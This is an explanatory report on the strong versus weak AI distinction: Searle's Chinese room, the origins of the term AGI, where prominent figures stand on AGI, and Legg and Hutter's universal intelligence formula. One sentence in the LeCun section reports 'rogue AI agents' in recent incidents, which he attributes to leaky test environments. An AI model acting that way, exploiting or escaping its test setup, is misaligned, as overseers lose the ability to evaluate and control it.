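# Strong and weak AI as positions on artificial general intelligence and its social impact

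## What "strong" and "weak" AI mean

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the ability of computers and robots to perform tasks traditionally associated with human or animal intelligence. The term also refers to the research field that has tried to produce this ability since the 1950s. People inside and outside the field have long disagreed about how far it can go. Some expect machines with intelligence as broad as a human's, or broader, and think these machines will determine AI's effect on society, good or bad. Others regard "general intelligence" as a poorly worked-out idea that current methods will not achieve, and want AI ethics to address the systems that companies and governments already use.

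The terms "strong AI" and "weak AI" have at least three meanings in this disagreement. The philosopher John Searle introduced them in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980) to name two views about whether a computer program can amount to a mind. Engineers use them to distinguish systems by breadth of ability. In debates about social impact, they refer to two outlooks on how AI will affect the world. Someone who mixes up these meanings can easily mistake an argument about understanding for an argument about jobs or weapons.

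### Searle's distinction: tools and minds

Weak AI, in Searle's sense, is the view that computers are useful for studying the mind because they let psychologists state and test their hypotheses more precisely. Searle did not object to this view. Strong AI, in his sense, claims that a suitably programmed computer literally understands things and has other mental states. It also claims that the program thereby explains how human beings think, though later discussion often omits this second claim.

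Searle's example was the work of Roger Schank and colleagues at Yale, who wrote programs that answered questions about short stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, it arrives burnt, and he storms out without paying. When asked whether the man ate the hamburger, Schank's program could answer "no", even though this isn't stated in the story, because it had a stored description of what usually happens in restaurants. Supporters of strong AI, as Searle defined it, took this to show that the machine understood the story and that people understand stories in the same way.

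Searle replied with a thought experiment, the Chinese room. He imagines himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing, which he cannot read. Instructions in English tell him which symbols to hand out in response to others, identifying them purely by shape. The people outside call the incoming batches a script, a story and questions, the instructions a program, and the symbols he hands back answers. With practice his answers become as good as a native speaker's, yet he understands no Chinese. A computer running the program has nothing that he lacks, so Searle concludes that it understands nothing either, and that running a program is never enough by itself for understanding. The systems reply, which he heard at Berkeley, is that the man is only one component, and that the understanding belongs to the whole system of man, rulebook, scratch paper and stored symbols. Searle answers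 that the man could memorise all of it, do the calculations in his head and work outdoors. The whole system would then be inside him, and he would still understand no Chinese.

The weak step in Searle's answer is his inference from "the man does not understand" to "nothing in the man understands". A defender of the systems reply can deny this inference by saying that the memorised program forms a second system, distinct from the English speaker who runs it. Searle considers this and finds no ground for it except that the system produces the right answers. But whether right answers are enough to show understanding is the point in dispute, so each side can accuse the other of begging the question. Most of the very large literature on the argument consists of attempts to refute it, but no single refutation is generally accepted.

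Searle's concessions matter more to the debate about general AI than his denials. He thinks that machines can think, since brains are machines, and that an artefact with the same causal powers as a brain could think too. He also sets no limit on how well a program can perform, and his thought experiment assumes that the program's answers are flawless. When critics told him that future engineers might build whatever causal processes the mind requires, he objected only that this abandoned the precise thesis he was attacking, that mental processes are computations over formal symbols. One can therefore fully accept the Chinese room argument and still expect computers to outperform people at everything people do.

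### The engineering sense: general and narrow

Engineers usually use "strong" and "weak" to describe the range of an AI system's abilities. *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) describes weak AI as narrower than human intelligence, as with chess computers and route planners, and strong AI as closer to human intelligence in flexibility or generality. Narrow AI is the more descriptive name for a system built for one task or a small family of tasks. Its counterpart is artificial general intelligence (AGI, or general AI), meaning AI whose competence is broad rather than tied to particular tasks. Definitions of AGI differ on how broad and how competent it must be.

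The earliest known use of "artificial general intelligence" is in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a 1997 draft paper by Mark Gubrud, a researcher in Maryland, about how factories that copy themselves molecule by molecule might upset the balance between armed states. Gubrud used the term for systems that match or exceed the human brain in complexity and speed, can acquire general knowledge and reason with it, and can replace human intelligence in practically any industrial or military operation. His examples range from managing a mine to planning a battle. He worried that replacing people with such machines would remove what had always limited the pace of an arms race, since people tire, make mistakes and sometimes refuse to fight.

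Few people noticed Gubrud's paper, and the term spread separately. Ben Goertzel, in *Who coined the term "AGI"?*, recalls that around 2002 he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on AI with broad abilities at the human level and beyond, and wanted a less provocative title than their working one, "Real AI". When he asked friends for ideas, Shane Legg, an AI researcher who had once worked for him, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel did not love it but found nothing better, and he learned of Gubrud's paper only some years later. He dates the book to 2005, while the AI researcher Pei Wang (2007), in *Artificial General Intelligence*, an online introduction that he still updates, gives 2006. A workshop of about forty people followed in 2006, then a conference series from 2008 and a journal from 2009.

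These researchers wanted a new word partly because the field had changed. According to Wang, AI began with the goal of building a thinking machine, but in the 1970s and 1980s the mainstream gradually turned to special-purpose programs, partly because the original problem had proved so hard. For many of the people at those early meetings, "AGI" meant what "AI" had originally meant, and the added "G" distinguished it from what the field had become. The letter also recalled the g factor, the statistical factor that accounts for the positive correlations among people's scores on different mental tests.

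The term "strong AI" already existed, and the futurist Ray Kurzweil was using it for roughly what Goertzel meant by artificial general intelligence. Goertzel had two objections to it. The first was that its natural opposite is "weak AI", which seemed an unfair description of a machine like the chess computer Deep Blue (Kurzweil avoided this by contrasting "strong" with "narrow"). The second was that philosophers already used the phrase to mean something else. Goertzel gives their meaning as the hypothesis that a system which behaves as if it has a mind should be assumed to have one, which is looser than what Searle wrote. Searle's strong AI is a thesis about programs. He thought it reasonable to credit a robot with a mind based on its behaviour alone, but only until one learned that a formal program accounted for that behaviour.

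Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every cognitive field. *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which also separates AGI from Searle's strong AI, gives the usual account of how superintelligence might arise. A machine with human-level intelligence could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. Writers call this runaway process an intelligence explosion, or the singularity. Much of the alarm about general AI concerns existential risks, which are risks of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future.

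### A mindless machine that could do every job

An engineer would call a machine strong AI if it could do any job, from accounting to surgery, even if it understood and experienced nothing, because its competence would be as broad as a human workforce's. Under Searle's distinction, the same machine would be weak AI, because it would only be a very good tool. Gubrud's definition explicitly covers such a machine. He wrote that his systems need not be "conscious", or have any ability irrelevant to their use, as long as they could replace human brains at work.

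A surgeon can lose her job to a machine, and a general can automate an army, whether or not the machines understand anything. Most of the fears and hopes about general AI would therefore remain even if someone proved that computers have no minds. In theory, a program might also have some dim form of understanding but be good at very little. Searle's strong AI would then be true, though engineers would still have only a narrow system.

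### Two outlooks on AI and society

In debates about social impact, the strong AI position is that general AI is possible and is the main threat or promise of AI. This report calls people who hold this position believers, whether they look forward to general AI or dread it. The weak AI position is that general AI is poorly theorised and out of reach of present methods, so ethics should focus on actual systems. This report calls people who hold that position sceptics. *Should we be afraid of AI?* similarly divides the field into people who do and do not believe in "true AI", such as HAL 9000 in *2001: A Space Odyssey* rather than Siri or a robot vacuum cleaner, and sides with the disbelievers. Neither position depends on whether the Chinese room argument is right, since a believer can think that the coming machines will be mindless and a sceptic can grant that some computer might one day have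 a mind.

*Strong and weak AI narratives*, by the media scholars Bory, Natale and Katzenbach (2024), is the fullest attempt to apply these old terms to public debate, specifically to the stories people tell about AI. Strong AI narratives describe AI as having humanlike or superhuman abilities, as in claims that a chatbot has come alive or that superintelligence is on its way. Weak AI narratives describe narrow systems and what they do. Both kinds appear in fiction and in factual reporting. Steven Soderbergh's thriller *Kimi* is about an ordinary voice assistant, while news reports sometimes describe existing software as if it were a person. Both also appear in private beliefs as well as public talk. One user of the companion chatbot Replika may think that it has feelings, while another sees a program that imitates conversation.

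Their main example is the large language model (LLM), a neural network that learns from large amounts of text to predict what comes next. Developers usually then train it further to follow instructions, reason and use tools. In the spring of 2022 Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer assigned to test the company's LaMDA model for hateful and discriminatory output, became convinced after long conversations with it that it was sentient. He told his colleagues, and after Google's management dismissed the claim, he took it to the press in June. Google fired him, and his claim led to an international argument about whether language models were turning into general AI.

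Lemoine compared LaMDA to a child of seven or eight who happened to know physics, and he did not describe it as a general intelligence. His claim was close to Searle's strong AI, in which a running program has a real mind, but he did not think the system matched an adult. The press debate turned this into a question about general AI. Bory and colleagues read the comparison with a child as blurring the strong and weak narratives, with strong AI pictured as immature but on its way. Part of the blurring, though, comes from their own category, which combines sentience and superhuman ability.

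Bory and colleagues argue that commentators kept measuring ChatGPT against human intelligence and declaring it a failure, when by the standards of narrow AI it was a great success that professionals were already using for a wide range of work. They see the same comparison with human intelligence in the open letter of March 2023, in which the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks, asked laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. They accept that the letter's fears about nonhuman minds may have some basis, but object that such fears draw attention and money away from bias, fake images and the copyright of artists and writers.

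In public policy, they find strong narratives in the preambles and weak ones in the rules. A draft report from a European Parliament committee in 2021 suggested thinking of AI as "the fifth element after air, earth, water and fire". China's 2017 development plan predicted that AI would grasp the psychology of groups and take the initiative in decisions. By contrast, the European Union's AI Act of 2024 defines an AI system as a machine-based system that infers from its inputs how to produce outputs such as predictions or recommendations. It also lists the uses that lawmakers consider high-risk, including biometrics, education and border control.

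The contrast is real, but some of the examples fit the "strong" label poorly. Bory and colleagues admit that likening AI to a natural element does not match the usual understanding of strong AI, and a White House text they quote, about new industries and the end of disease, does not mention humanlike machines. Much of this is ordinary political hyperbole about a new technology. They also chose their cases to illustrate a framework and did not count anything, so their claim that strong narratives dominate the coverage of LLMs rests on examples and earlier scholarship. They are not neutral either, since they end by calling for weak AI narratives to be put at the centre of public debate, which places them close to the sceptics.

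Bory and colleagues' framework also assumes that every existing AI system is domain-specific, a premise that many people now reject. They count chatting with people as one narrow task among others. But prominent computer scientists have argued that LLMs already amount to AGI, as Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* reports. *Can AI systems have free will?* names Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig as holding this view and the philosopher Luciano Floridi as opposing it. Floridi sees in current systems a new kind of agency without humanlike intelligence. The framework uses "weak" to mean both "narrow" and "already here", but those two can no longer be assumed to coincide. If Agüera y Arcas and Norvig are right, a sober description of what an LLM does in an office today is a story about both an existing system and general AI, which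 the framework does not allow for.

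## Four claims on which believers and sceptics differ

Believers and sceptics disagree mostly about four claims, and a person could accept some of these without the others. The coherence claim is that "general AI" refers to a definite, non-contradictory property, so that there is a fact about whether a given machine has it. The possibility claim is that some machine could have general intelligence, however long it takes and however engineers build it. The method claim is that extending present methods will produce general AI. The priority claim is that general AI should rank first among the ethical concerns about AI.

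Believers accept that general AI is possible and that it matters more than anything else about AI, but they need not accept that LLMs will become it. Sceptics doubt that the concept of general AI is coherent, and they reject the claims that LLMs will become it and that it matters most, but they can leave open whether it is possible. The two positions are therefore not exact opposites, and a believer can agree with sceptics that LLMs will never become general AI.

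### Which claims entail which

The method claim entails the possibility claim, since engineers can only build what can exist. The possibility claim presupposes that general AI is a coherent concept, because if "general AI" doesn't refer to a definite property, the claim that some machine could have it is neither true nor false.

Neither inference holds in reverse. A coherent idea can still be impossible, as with a perpetual-motion machine, which is easy to define but ruled out by physics. Doubts about a method also don't show that the goal is impossible. Inventors who strapped on wings and flapped them were using a hopeless method, but powered flight was possible.

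Much of the evidence that sceptics cite concerns only the method for reaching AGI. Fortune (2025) quotes Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, as denying that "just scaling up LLMs" will lead to human-level AI. It also reports that over three-quarters of respondents to a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce AGI. LeCun's remark and the survey result both concern only scaling, which means making the same kind of system larger. Laboratories can extend present methods in other ways, such as by adding new forms of training, memory or tools. The survey also predates the rapid advances of 2025 and 2026.

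To argue that general AI is a priority, and not just possible, a believer has to claim that it may come soon enough to need attention now, that its effects would be very large, that work today could improve those effects, and that the harms of existing systems matter less. Sceptics reject different parts of this argument. The World Economic Forum's 2018 article *In order to prepare for the impact of AI* lists Selmer Bringsjord and Drew McDermott as believing that AI cannot outsmart humanity. It lists Margaret Boden and Oren Etzioni as believing that human-level AI may come in the distant future, but that it is far too early to worry. LeCun expects superhuman machines but denies that they would want to dominate anyone.

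A believer also does not strictly need the possibility claim to argue for priority, because people can sensibly prepare for something that may turn out to be impossible, as long as nobody has ruled it out. The same article compares AGI with asteroids. In the 1990s the US Congress had NASA track large ones, although the odds of a collision were about one in 5,000 per century. The article suggests that the odds of an AGI catastrophe over the coming century could be as high as one in a hundred or even one in ten, 50 or 500 times greater. The AGI odds are one author's judgement, based on the pace of research and the strength of expert concern. The comparison also supports less than the priority claim, because Congress did not put asteroids ahead of every other danger.

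### Where prominent figures stand

LeCun fits neither camp. He says in The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* that there is "no such thing as general intelligence", because human intelligence, the usual model for it, is itself specialised. Yet The Decoder also reports that, while at Meta, he wrote that there was "no doubt" that AI would one day be more intelligent than humans in every domain that humans can handle. He therefore rejects the term "general intelligence" but expects machines that most people would call general AI.

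LeCun does not expect human-level AI soon, or from LLMs. *LeCun Questions Superintelligence Hype* (MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, 2026) reports that when asked at a summit in India whether superintelligence would arrive in the near term, he answered "Possibly not in mine", apparently meaning his lifetime. In a lecture reported by Brown University (2026), he dismissed the industry's bet that LLMs will reach human-level intelligence. He repeated in Paris that September that they are not a viable path to humanlike intelligence (Alliancy, *les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence humaine*, 2026). On priority, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026) reports that he is not worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity, and that he blames recent incidents with rogue AI agents on leaky, badly designed test environments.

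Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, publicly called LeCun "just plain incorrect" about general intelligence. But the two sounded alike at Davos in January 2026, when Hassabis described current systems as "nowhere near" AGI. Fortune (2026) interpreted both men as saying that LLMs are not a path to human-level intelligence. Later that year Hassabis told a Google conference that AGI was possible within five years and would be ten times the Industrial Revolution at ten times the speed, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity "in the foothills of the singularity"* (2026). His view of the method claim is unclear, because "nowhere near" described the systems of that January and not what his company might add to them.

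Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of LLMs, called them "deeply flawed imitators" in an October 2025 lecture reported by R&D World. He suggested that AGI might not be the right goal, at least for now, and preferred AlphaFold 3, a program that only predicts the structure of biological molecules. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026), which LeCun co-wrote, lists Marcus in its references as a co-author of a 2025 definition of AGI. The definition requires the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Since Marcus helped to write it, he probably considers AGI a coherent concept, despite his doubts about pursuing it now.

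The linguist Emily Bender and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru come closest to the full sceptical position. In *The Myth of AGI*, Hanna and Bender (2025) argue that AGI has no precise meaning and that talk of it distracts from present social and political problems. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Bender (2026) extends the complaint to the term "AI", which she thinks lumps together unrelated technologies. In an abstract reproduced by the Center for Genetics and Society, Gebru and Émile Torres object that researchers pursue AGI without seriously asking whether anyone can or should build it. In its summary of their paper, Gebru's research institute, DAIR, emphasises harm to marginalised groups and the centralisation of power.

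There is less evidence of the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell's position. *Stop treating ‘AGI’ as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) cites her among researchers who contest the motives, values or scientific standing of claims about AGI. The philosopher Nick Bostrom and the futurist Ray Kurzweil are the closest to plain believers, though Bostrom is more fearful and Kurzweil more hopeful. In the table, a dash means the cited statements do not address the claim.

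| Person | Coherence | Possibility | Method | Priority | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom, as others report him | Implied | Accepts | — | Worries that AGI could threaten humanity's existence | World Economic Forum |
| Hassabis | Accepts | Accepts, perhaps within five years | Unclear; systems of January 2026 "nowhere near" | Expects enormous change; gives no ranking of concerns | The Decoder, Fortune, The Decoder |
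| LeCun | Rejects | Expects superhuman machines | Rejects for LLMs | Rejects | The Decoder, Alliancy, Forlini |
| Marcus | Accepts, as co-author of a definition | Implied: he has called the brain a biological computer | Rejects for LLMs | Doubts that AGI is the right goal now | Goldfeder and colleagues, Bender, R&D World |
| Mitchell, as others cite her | Among critics of claims about AGI | — | — | — | *Stop treating ‘AGI’ as the north-star goal of AI research* |
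| Gebru | Rejects: calls AGI undefined | Questions | — | Rejects | Center for Genetics and Society, DAIR |
| Bender | Rejects | Calls the computability of intelligence an unfounded assumption | Rejects: LLMs handle only the form of language | Rejects | Bender, Hanna and Bender |
| Kurzweil, as his critics describe him | Implied | Accepts | — | Expects limitless abundance | Hanna and Bender |

None of the eight plainly endorses the method claim in these statements. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, came much closer when he told an interviewer in 2026 that he was "70 to 80% there" on whether AGI had arrived, and that he expected to have it within a couple of years.

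### Calling general AI both meaningless and unattainable

Sceptics often say that "general AI" is a meaningless term and also that nobody is about to achieve it. On one podcast, LeCun said both that the concept of general intelligence "makes absolutely no sense" and that people who expect AGI in a year or two are delusional. If the term had no meaning, his prediction would have none either, because nobody can predict that AGI won't arrive soon without some idea of what it would be.

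The sceptic can argue that every precise meaning of "general AI" makes the goal trivial, already met or out of reach. Competence at every computable task is out of reach because, as Goldfeder and colleagues argue, a system that spreads finite energy over infinitely many tasks has almost none left for each. By contrast, Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, has said that AGI already exists. His test was an AI agent that creates a briefly popular app worth a billion dollars, and he conceded that 100,000 such agents had no chance of building Nvidia. A leaked agreement between Microsoft and OpenAI set the threshold at $100 billion in profit, which is trivial as a measure of intelligence because a company could reach it by selling enough narrow products.

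Put this way, the objection is consistent. It accuses enthusiasts of equivocating, because they announce success by a modest standard and then claim the importance that belongs to a grand one. A dispute in November 2026 shows how easily the standard shifts. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, that he had developed with the company's model Claude. Two organisations that reviewed the proof's computer code were confident it was correct, according to Business Today's *Anthropic's Claude AI takes on 167 year old maths mystery*. Elon Musk said that superintelligence had arrived. LeCun replied that machines still could not drive unaided in all conditions, which most 17-year-olds learn in 20 hours of practice, as NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'*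 (2026) reports. Musk and LeCun were judging AI by different standards, and the proof and the limits on driving did not refute each other.

The dilemma works only if it covers every serious meaning, and it has trouble with one in the middle, a machine that can do, or learn to do, what people can do. Goldfeder and colleagues fault definitions of this kind mainly for inconsistency, because they think human abilities are too specialised to be called "general", but this is an objection to the label. Their proposed goal, superhuman adaptable intelligence, is a system that can learn to exceed humans at any human task and to do useful tasks beyond the human range. They present this as achievable, though it is more demanding than matching an educated adult, so they cannot dismiss the human standard as out of reach, and that standard is hardly trivial. They also leave "useful" undefined, so they do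 not fully meet the demand for precision themselves.

### Fearing or promising what nobody can define

Believers have a similar problem, because they predict paradise or extinction from a technology that they struggle to describe. The AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the industry, quotes OpenAI's 2015 founding announcement, in which the company said it was hard to fathom how much human-level AI could benefit society and equally hard to imagine how much damage it could do. Mark Zuckerberg has said that he has no "one-sentence, pithy definition" of AGI. Hanna and Bender argue that this vagueness lets executives raise billions without being accountable for any particular result.

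One reply is that people rightly feared epidemics long before they had a germ theory. In 1377 the port of Ragusa, now Dubrovnik, made travellers from plague areas wait in isolation for a month before entering, about five centuries before scientists identified the bacterium that causes plague. People did not need a correct definition of the disease to see that it killed and spread between towns.

The reply shows that a fear can be reasonable without a theory. But the people of Ragusa could point to the dead, and there is no agreed case of a dangerous general AI. Believers can narrow this gap by describing the danger through its effects, as Gubrud did when he defined such machines by the human work they could take over. That gives people something to watch for, much as symptoms did, but it doesn't tell them whether a precaution works. Gebru and Torres argue that engineers can evaluate a system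 built for a specific application but cannot properly test an undefined one for safety.

The comparison also supports warnings about general AI better than promises of it. A city may close its gates against a vague threat, accept some losses, and reopen them later. An investor or government paying for a promised benefit has more reason to ask exactly what it will receive.

### From "ill-theorised" to "unattainable"

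Bender provides much of the argument that nobody has a good theory of intelligence, though she does not conclude outright from this that nobody will build it. She goes back to a conjecture in the 1955 proposal for the workshop that gave AI its name, that people could describe every feature of intelligence precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. In her view, the field assumed from then on that learning and intelligence were computable.

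Evolution is a counterexample to the inference, because it produced human intelligence without any theory. Hassabis finds it remarkable that brains which evolved for hunting and gathering invented chess, science and the 747. Deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks, is a closer counterexample. Engineers choose a network's structure and a measure of error, and the training process adjusts the network's internal numbers to reduce the error. Nobody writes out the rules that the finished system follows. Goldfeder and colleagues, despite their doubts about generality, expect engineers to need less and less knowledge of proteins to build a system that predicts how proteins fold. Engineers have therefore needed less than the conjecture of 1955 required. They can produce some abilities without describing them first, although whatever a computer learns must still be computable.

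Both examples depended on feedback. Natural selection acted through survival and reproduction, and protein-folding programs learned from known structures. General intelligence has no agreed test, so developers could end up improving whatever they happen to measure. This is a real obstacle, but evolution produced general intelligence without having it as a target.

The lack of a theory is a bigger problem for claims that general AI has arrived. Bender argues that developers infer broad capabilities from finite sets of test questions, and that this inference has no support without an account of how a system gets its answers. The argument also applies to sceptics, because someone who does not know what general intelligence requires cannot be sure that LLMs lack it. LeCun is in a stronger position because he offers an account of intelligence as the ability to predict the consequences of actions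 and to plan with those predictions. His case against LLMs depends on whether that account is right.

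## General intelligence as competence at any task

On the most demanding reading of "general", a machine with general intelligence could do any task. No machine could meet that standard literally. Majumdar (2026) points out in *The Relativity of AGI* that some precisely stated tasks are beyond every computer program. One is the halting problem, which is to work out, for any program, whether it will ever finish running. Other tasks conflict with each other. For example, two games might each require a player to step left or right, with no turning back. In one game, left leads to a lifetime of rewards and right leads to nothing, and in the other the results are reversed. A player who cannot tell the games apart before moving has no strategy that reliably succeeds in both.

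One can instead require good average performance over all possible tasks. This is still extremely demanding, but it is precise enough to write as a formula.

### Universal intelligence

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, reviewed definitions of intelligence by psychologists and AI researchers and condensed them into one: "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". An agent is anything that acts and receives feedback, such as a person, a dog or a program. In one of their examples, a player guesses how many heads two tossed coins will show, sees the result, and wins a dollar if the guess was right. The player is the agent, and the coins and the payout are the environment. The universal intelligence of an agent is

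$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)} \, V_\mu^\pi$$

- $\pi$ is the agent, described as a rule for choosing the next action given everything that has happened so far.
- $\mu$ is an environment, described as a rule that fixes the probabilities of what the agent will observe and earn next.
- $E$ is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and in which the rewards never add up to more than 1.
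- $V_\mu^\pi$ is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in that environment, a number from 0 to 1.
- $K(\mu)$ is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. The program has to run on some particular universal computer, which Legg and Hutter call the reference machine.
- $2^{-K(\mu)}$ is the environment's weight. Each extra bit of complexity halves it.
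- $\Sigma$ is the instruction to multiply weight by reward for every environment and add up the results. The total, $\Upsilon$ (upsilon), is the agent's score.

Some weighting is unavoidable, because nobody can spread equal weights over infinitely many environments. Legg and Hutter favour simple environments because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. Asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8, most people answer 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also produces those four numbers, but gives 58 next. IQ tests mark 10 as correct, so Legg and Hutter consider a preference for simplicity part of what people mean by intelligence. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports their effort to tie intelligence to good decisions in many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor.

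The chess computer Deep Blue would score very low. Chess takes a fairly long program to describe, so the measure gives it little weight, and Deep Blue could do nothing else. Legg and Hutter rank it below a crude program that keeps a table of which actions have led to rewards. They also wondered whether some learning algorithms might already outscore a human, because much of the brain processes signals from human sense organs and is therefore "quite specialised". LeCun used almost the same words in a Paris talk, quoted in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, to explain why his group at Meta disliked the term AGI.

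AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter had defined earlier, gets the highest possible score. It considers every environment consistent with its experience so far, gives more weight to the simpler ones, and picks the action with the greatest expected reward over the whole future. Nobody can build AIXI because no program can carry out the calculation.

### How the ranking depends on the reference machine

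A small example with three environments illustrates the sum. A specialist earns all of the possible reward in the simplest environment and none in the others, while a generalist earns 0.6 of the possible reward in each.

| Environment | Complexity in bits | Weight | Specialist's reward | Generalist's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1/4 | 1 | 0.6 |
| B | 3 | 1/8 | 0 | 0.6 |
| C | 5 | 1/32 | 0 | 0.6 |
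| Weighted total | | | 0.25 | about 0.244 |

The specialist narrowly wins despite failing in two of the three environments. An agent can therefore earn a high score without breadth by succeeding in a few environments that carry most of the weight. If A instead has complexity 3 and B has complexity 2, the specialist's total drops to 0.125 while the generalist's stays at about 0.244, so the generalist wins.

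A different reference machine could produce this swap, because a program that is short in one computer's language may be longer in another's. Legg and Hutter consider the effect minor. Any universal computer can simulate any other by using a translation program, so changing the machine changes every complexity by at most the length of that program. But complexity is an exponent in their formula, so a ten-bit translation program can change an environment's weight by a factor of up to 1,024.

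Leike and Hutter's *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) proves that scores on Hutter's own measure of intelligence depend heavily on how environments are weighted. The paper constructs an environment that gives no reward ever again after AIXI's first action and full reward after any other. When this environment gets nearly all the weight, AIXI, supposedly the most intelligent agent possible, scores close to zero, while agents that start differently score close to 1. With a suitable choice of weights, any agent that a computer can run, even one that does nothing, can score as close to the maximum as one likes. The paper concludes that the measure is "entirely subjective".

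Leike and Hutter call the reference machines in their proofs unnatural. To exclude such machines, a defender of universal intelligence would need a satisfactory definition of a natural one, and nobody has found one. Requiring a short translation program to and from some standard machine doesn't help, because someone still has to choose the standard.

*A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) offers another defence, for programs that predict sequences. The choice of reference machine matters only while the sequence is short, because enough data eventually outweighs the initial bias. This works for a predictor because it sees the next symbol whatever it guessed, but an agent sees only the results of the actions it takes. Leike and Hutter describe a version of AIXI whose weights make it expect permanent disaster if it departs from a fixed routine. As long as the routine gives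 tolerable rewards, AIXI never departs from it and so never collects the evidence that would correct this expectation.

Kolmogorov complexity is also incomputable. Confirming that a program is the shortest for its job would require ruling out every shorter program, and no general method can tell whether a program that is still running will ever stop. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) therefore describes the measure as "only asymptotically computable", meaning that more computation brings an estimate closer to the true value but is not guaranteed to reach it. A tester would have to sample a finite number of environments and replace Kolmogorov complexity with something computable, such as a measure that also counts a program's running time.

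Legg and Hutter reply that a definition can be sound even if nobody can fully test for it. Mathematicians define a random sequence as one with no regularity of any kind, though nobody can check for every regularity. If they defined randomness as passing a fixed list of tests, someone could construct an obviously patterned sequence that passed. This is a good answer to the complaint about computability, since incomputability limits only what anyone can know about an agent's score. It doesn't solve the reference machine problem, because an agent has no score until someone chooses a reference machine.

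### The no-free-lunch theorem

Some critics have argued that universal intelligence is impossible in principle because of the no-free-lunch theorem, which David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997. The theorem concerns methods of searching for the best value of an unknown function that never try the same input twice. Any two such methods do equally well on average if every possible function between a finite set of inputs and a finite set of outputs counts equally. In a parallel result for learning, any two ways of guessing a function's unseen values are right equally often under the same weighting.

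Only eight functions assign a yes or no to each of three points, so one can check the result for learning by hand.

| Point 1 | Point 2 | Point 3 |
|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes |
| yes | yes | no |
| yes | no | yes |
| yes | no | no |
| no | yes | yes |
| no | yes | no |
| no | no | yes |
| no | no | no |

Suppose a learner has seen "yes" at point 1 and "yes" at point 2. Two functions fit these answers, one giving "yes" at point 3 and the other "no", so either guess is right half the time. The same is true for any other pair of answers. A learner who expects patterns to continue therefore does no better than one who expects them to break or one who flips a coin.

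The result depends on treating all eight functions as equally likely. Suppose constant functions are more common, so that "all yes" and "all no" each have a probability of 1/4 and the other six have 1/12 each. After two yeses, a third yes is three times as likely as a no. Averaged over all cases, the learner who expects repeated answers to continue is right two-thirds of the time, compared with one-third for the learner who expects them to change.

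Counting functions equally is a strong assumption about the world, although it may look neutral. With 100 points there are more than 10³⁰ yes-or-no functions, and almost none of them has a description much shorter than a full list of its values. Counting them all equally means assuming that what we have seen gives no clue to what we haven't. Human experience is very different, since objects keep falling, seasons return, and a medicine that helped a thousand patients will probably help the next one.

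Legg and Hutter dismiss the objection in a sentence because they do not count environments equally. They allow that someone might prove a broader theorem that limits every agent a computer can run, but in 2007 they knew of none. The no-free-lunch argument still implies that a learner succeeds only when its built-in assumptions suit the problems it meets, which rules out a learner with no assumptions. But it leaves open the possibility that one learner's assumptions could suit nearly all the problems in the physical world, from protein folding to tax law.

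### Whether people are general

In December 2025 LeCun's podcast remarks against general intelligence turned this old technical argument into a public quarrel. As The Decoder reported, Hassabis replied on X that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence, and that brains are "in fact extremely general". Musk joined in with a post that read "Demis is right", according to the investment platform Webull. A few months later Goldfeder and colleagues, LeCun among them, set out the sceptical case in full:

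1. Evolution fitted human abilities to the tasks that mattered for survival.
2. Humans cannot learn many other tasks to a high level.
3. Human intelligence is therefore specialised, and a machine that matched it would not be general.
4. No machine with finite resources can be good at every computable task.
5. "AGI" therefore describes either something that is not general or something that nobody can build, and the field needs a different goal.

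They support the claim that evolution specialised the human mind with Moravec's paradox, the observation that computers struggle with things people find easy, like walking, and do well at things people find hard, like chess. Walking feels easy because human ancestors depended on it. To show how badly people do outside their speciality, they argue that Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the greatest chess player in history, is good at chess only by human standards, since it is not particularly difficult to write a program that plays far better. On the podcast, LeCun said this is because chess requires searching a huge tree of possible moves, and people lack the memory for it.

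Hassabis granted that Carlsen, with limited memory and limited time for each move, may not play optimally, but replied that human brains invented chess. Although this changes the subject from playing to inventing, it points to a weakness in the example. Carlsen's losses to computers show that the human level at chess is low, whereas generality concerns how many things a mind can learn. A person who learns chess, plumbing and Portuguese to a middling standard has broad abilities even if a machine beats her at each. People also wrote the programs that beat Carlsen, so how good humans are at chess depends on whether their tools count. Echolocation, which Goldfeder and colleagues also mention, is better evidence for specialisation, because many animals have this ability and people cannot match it.

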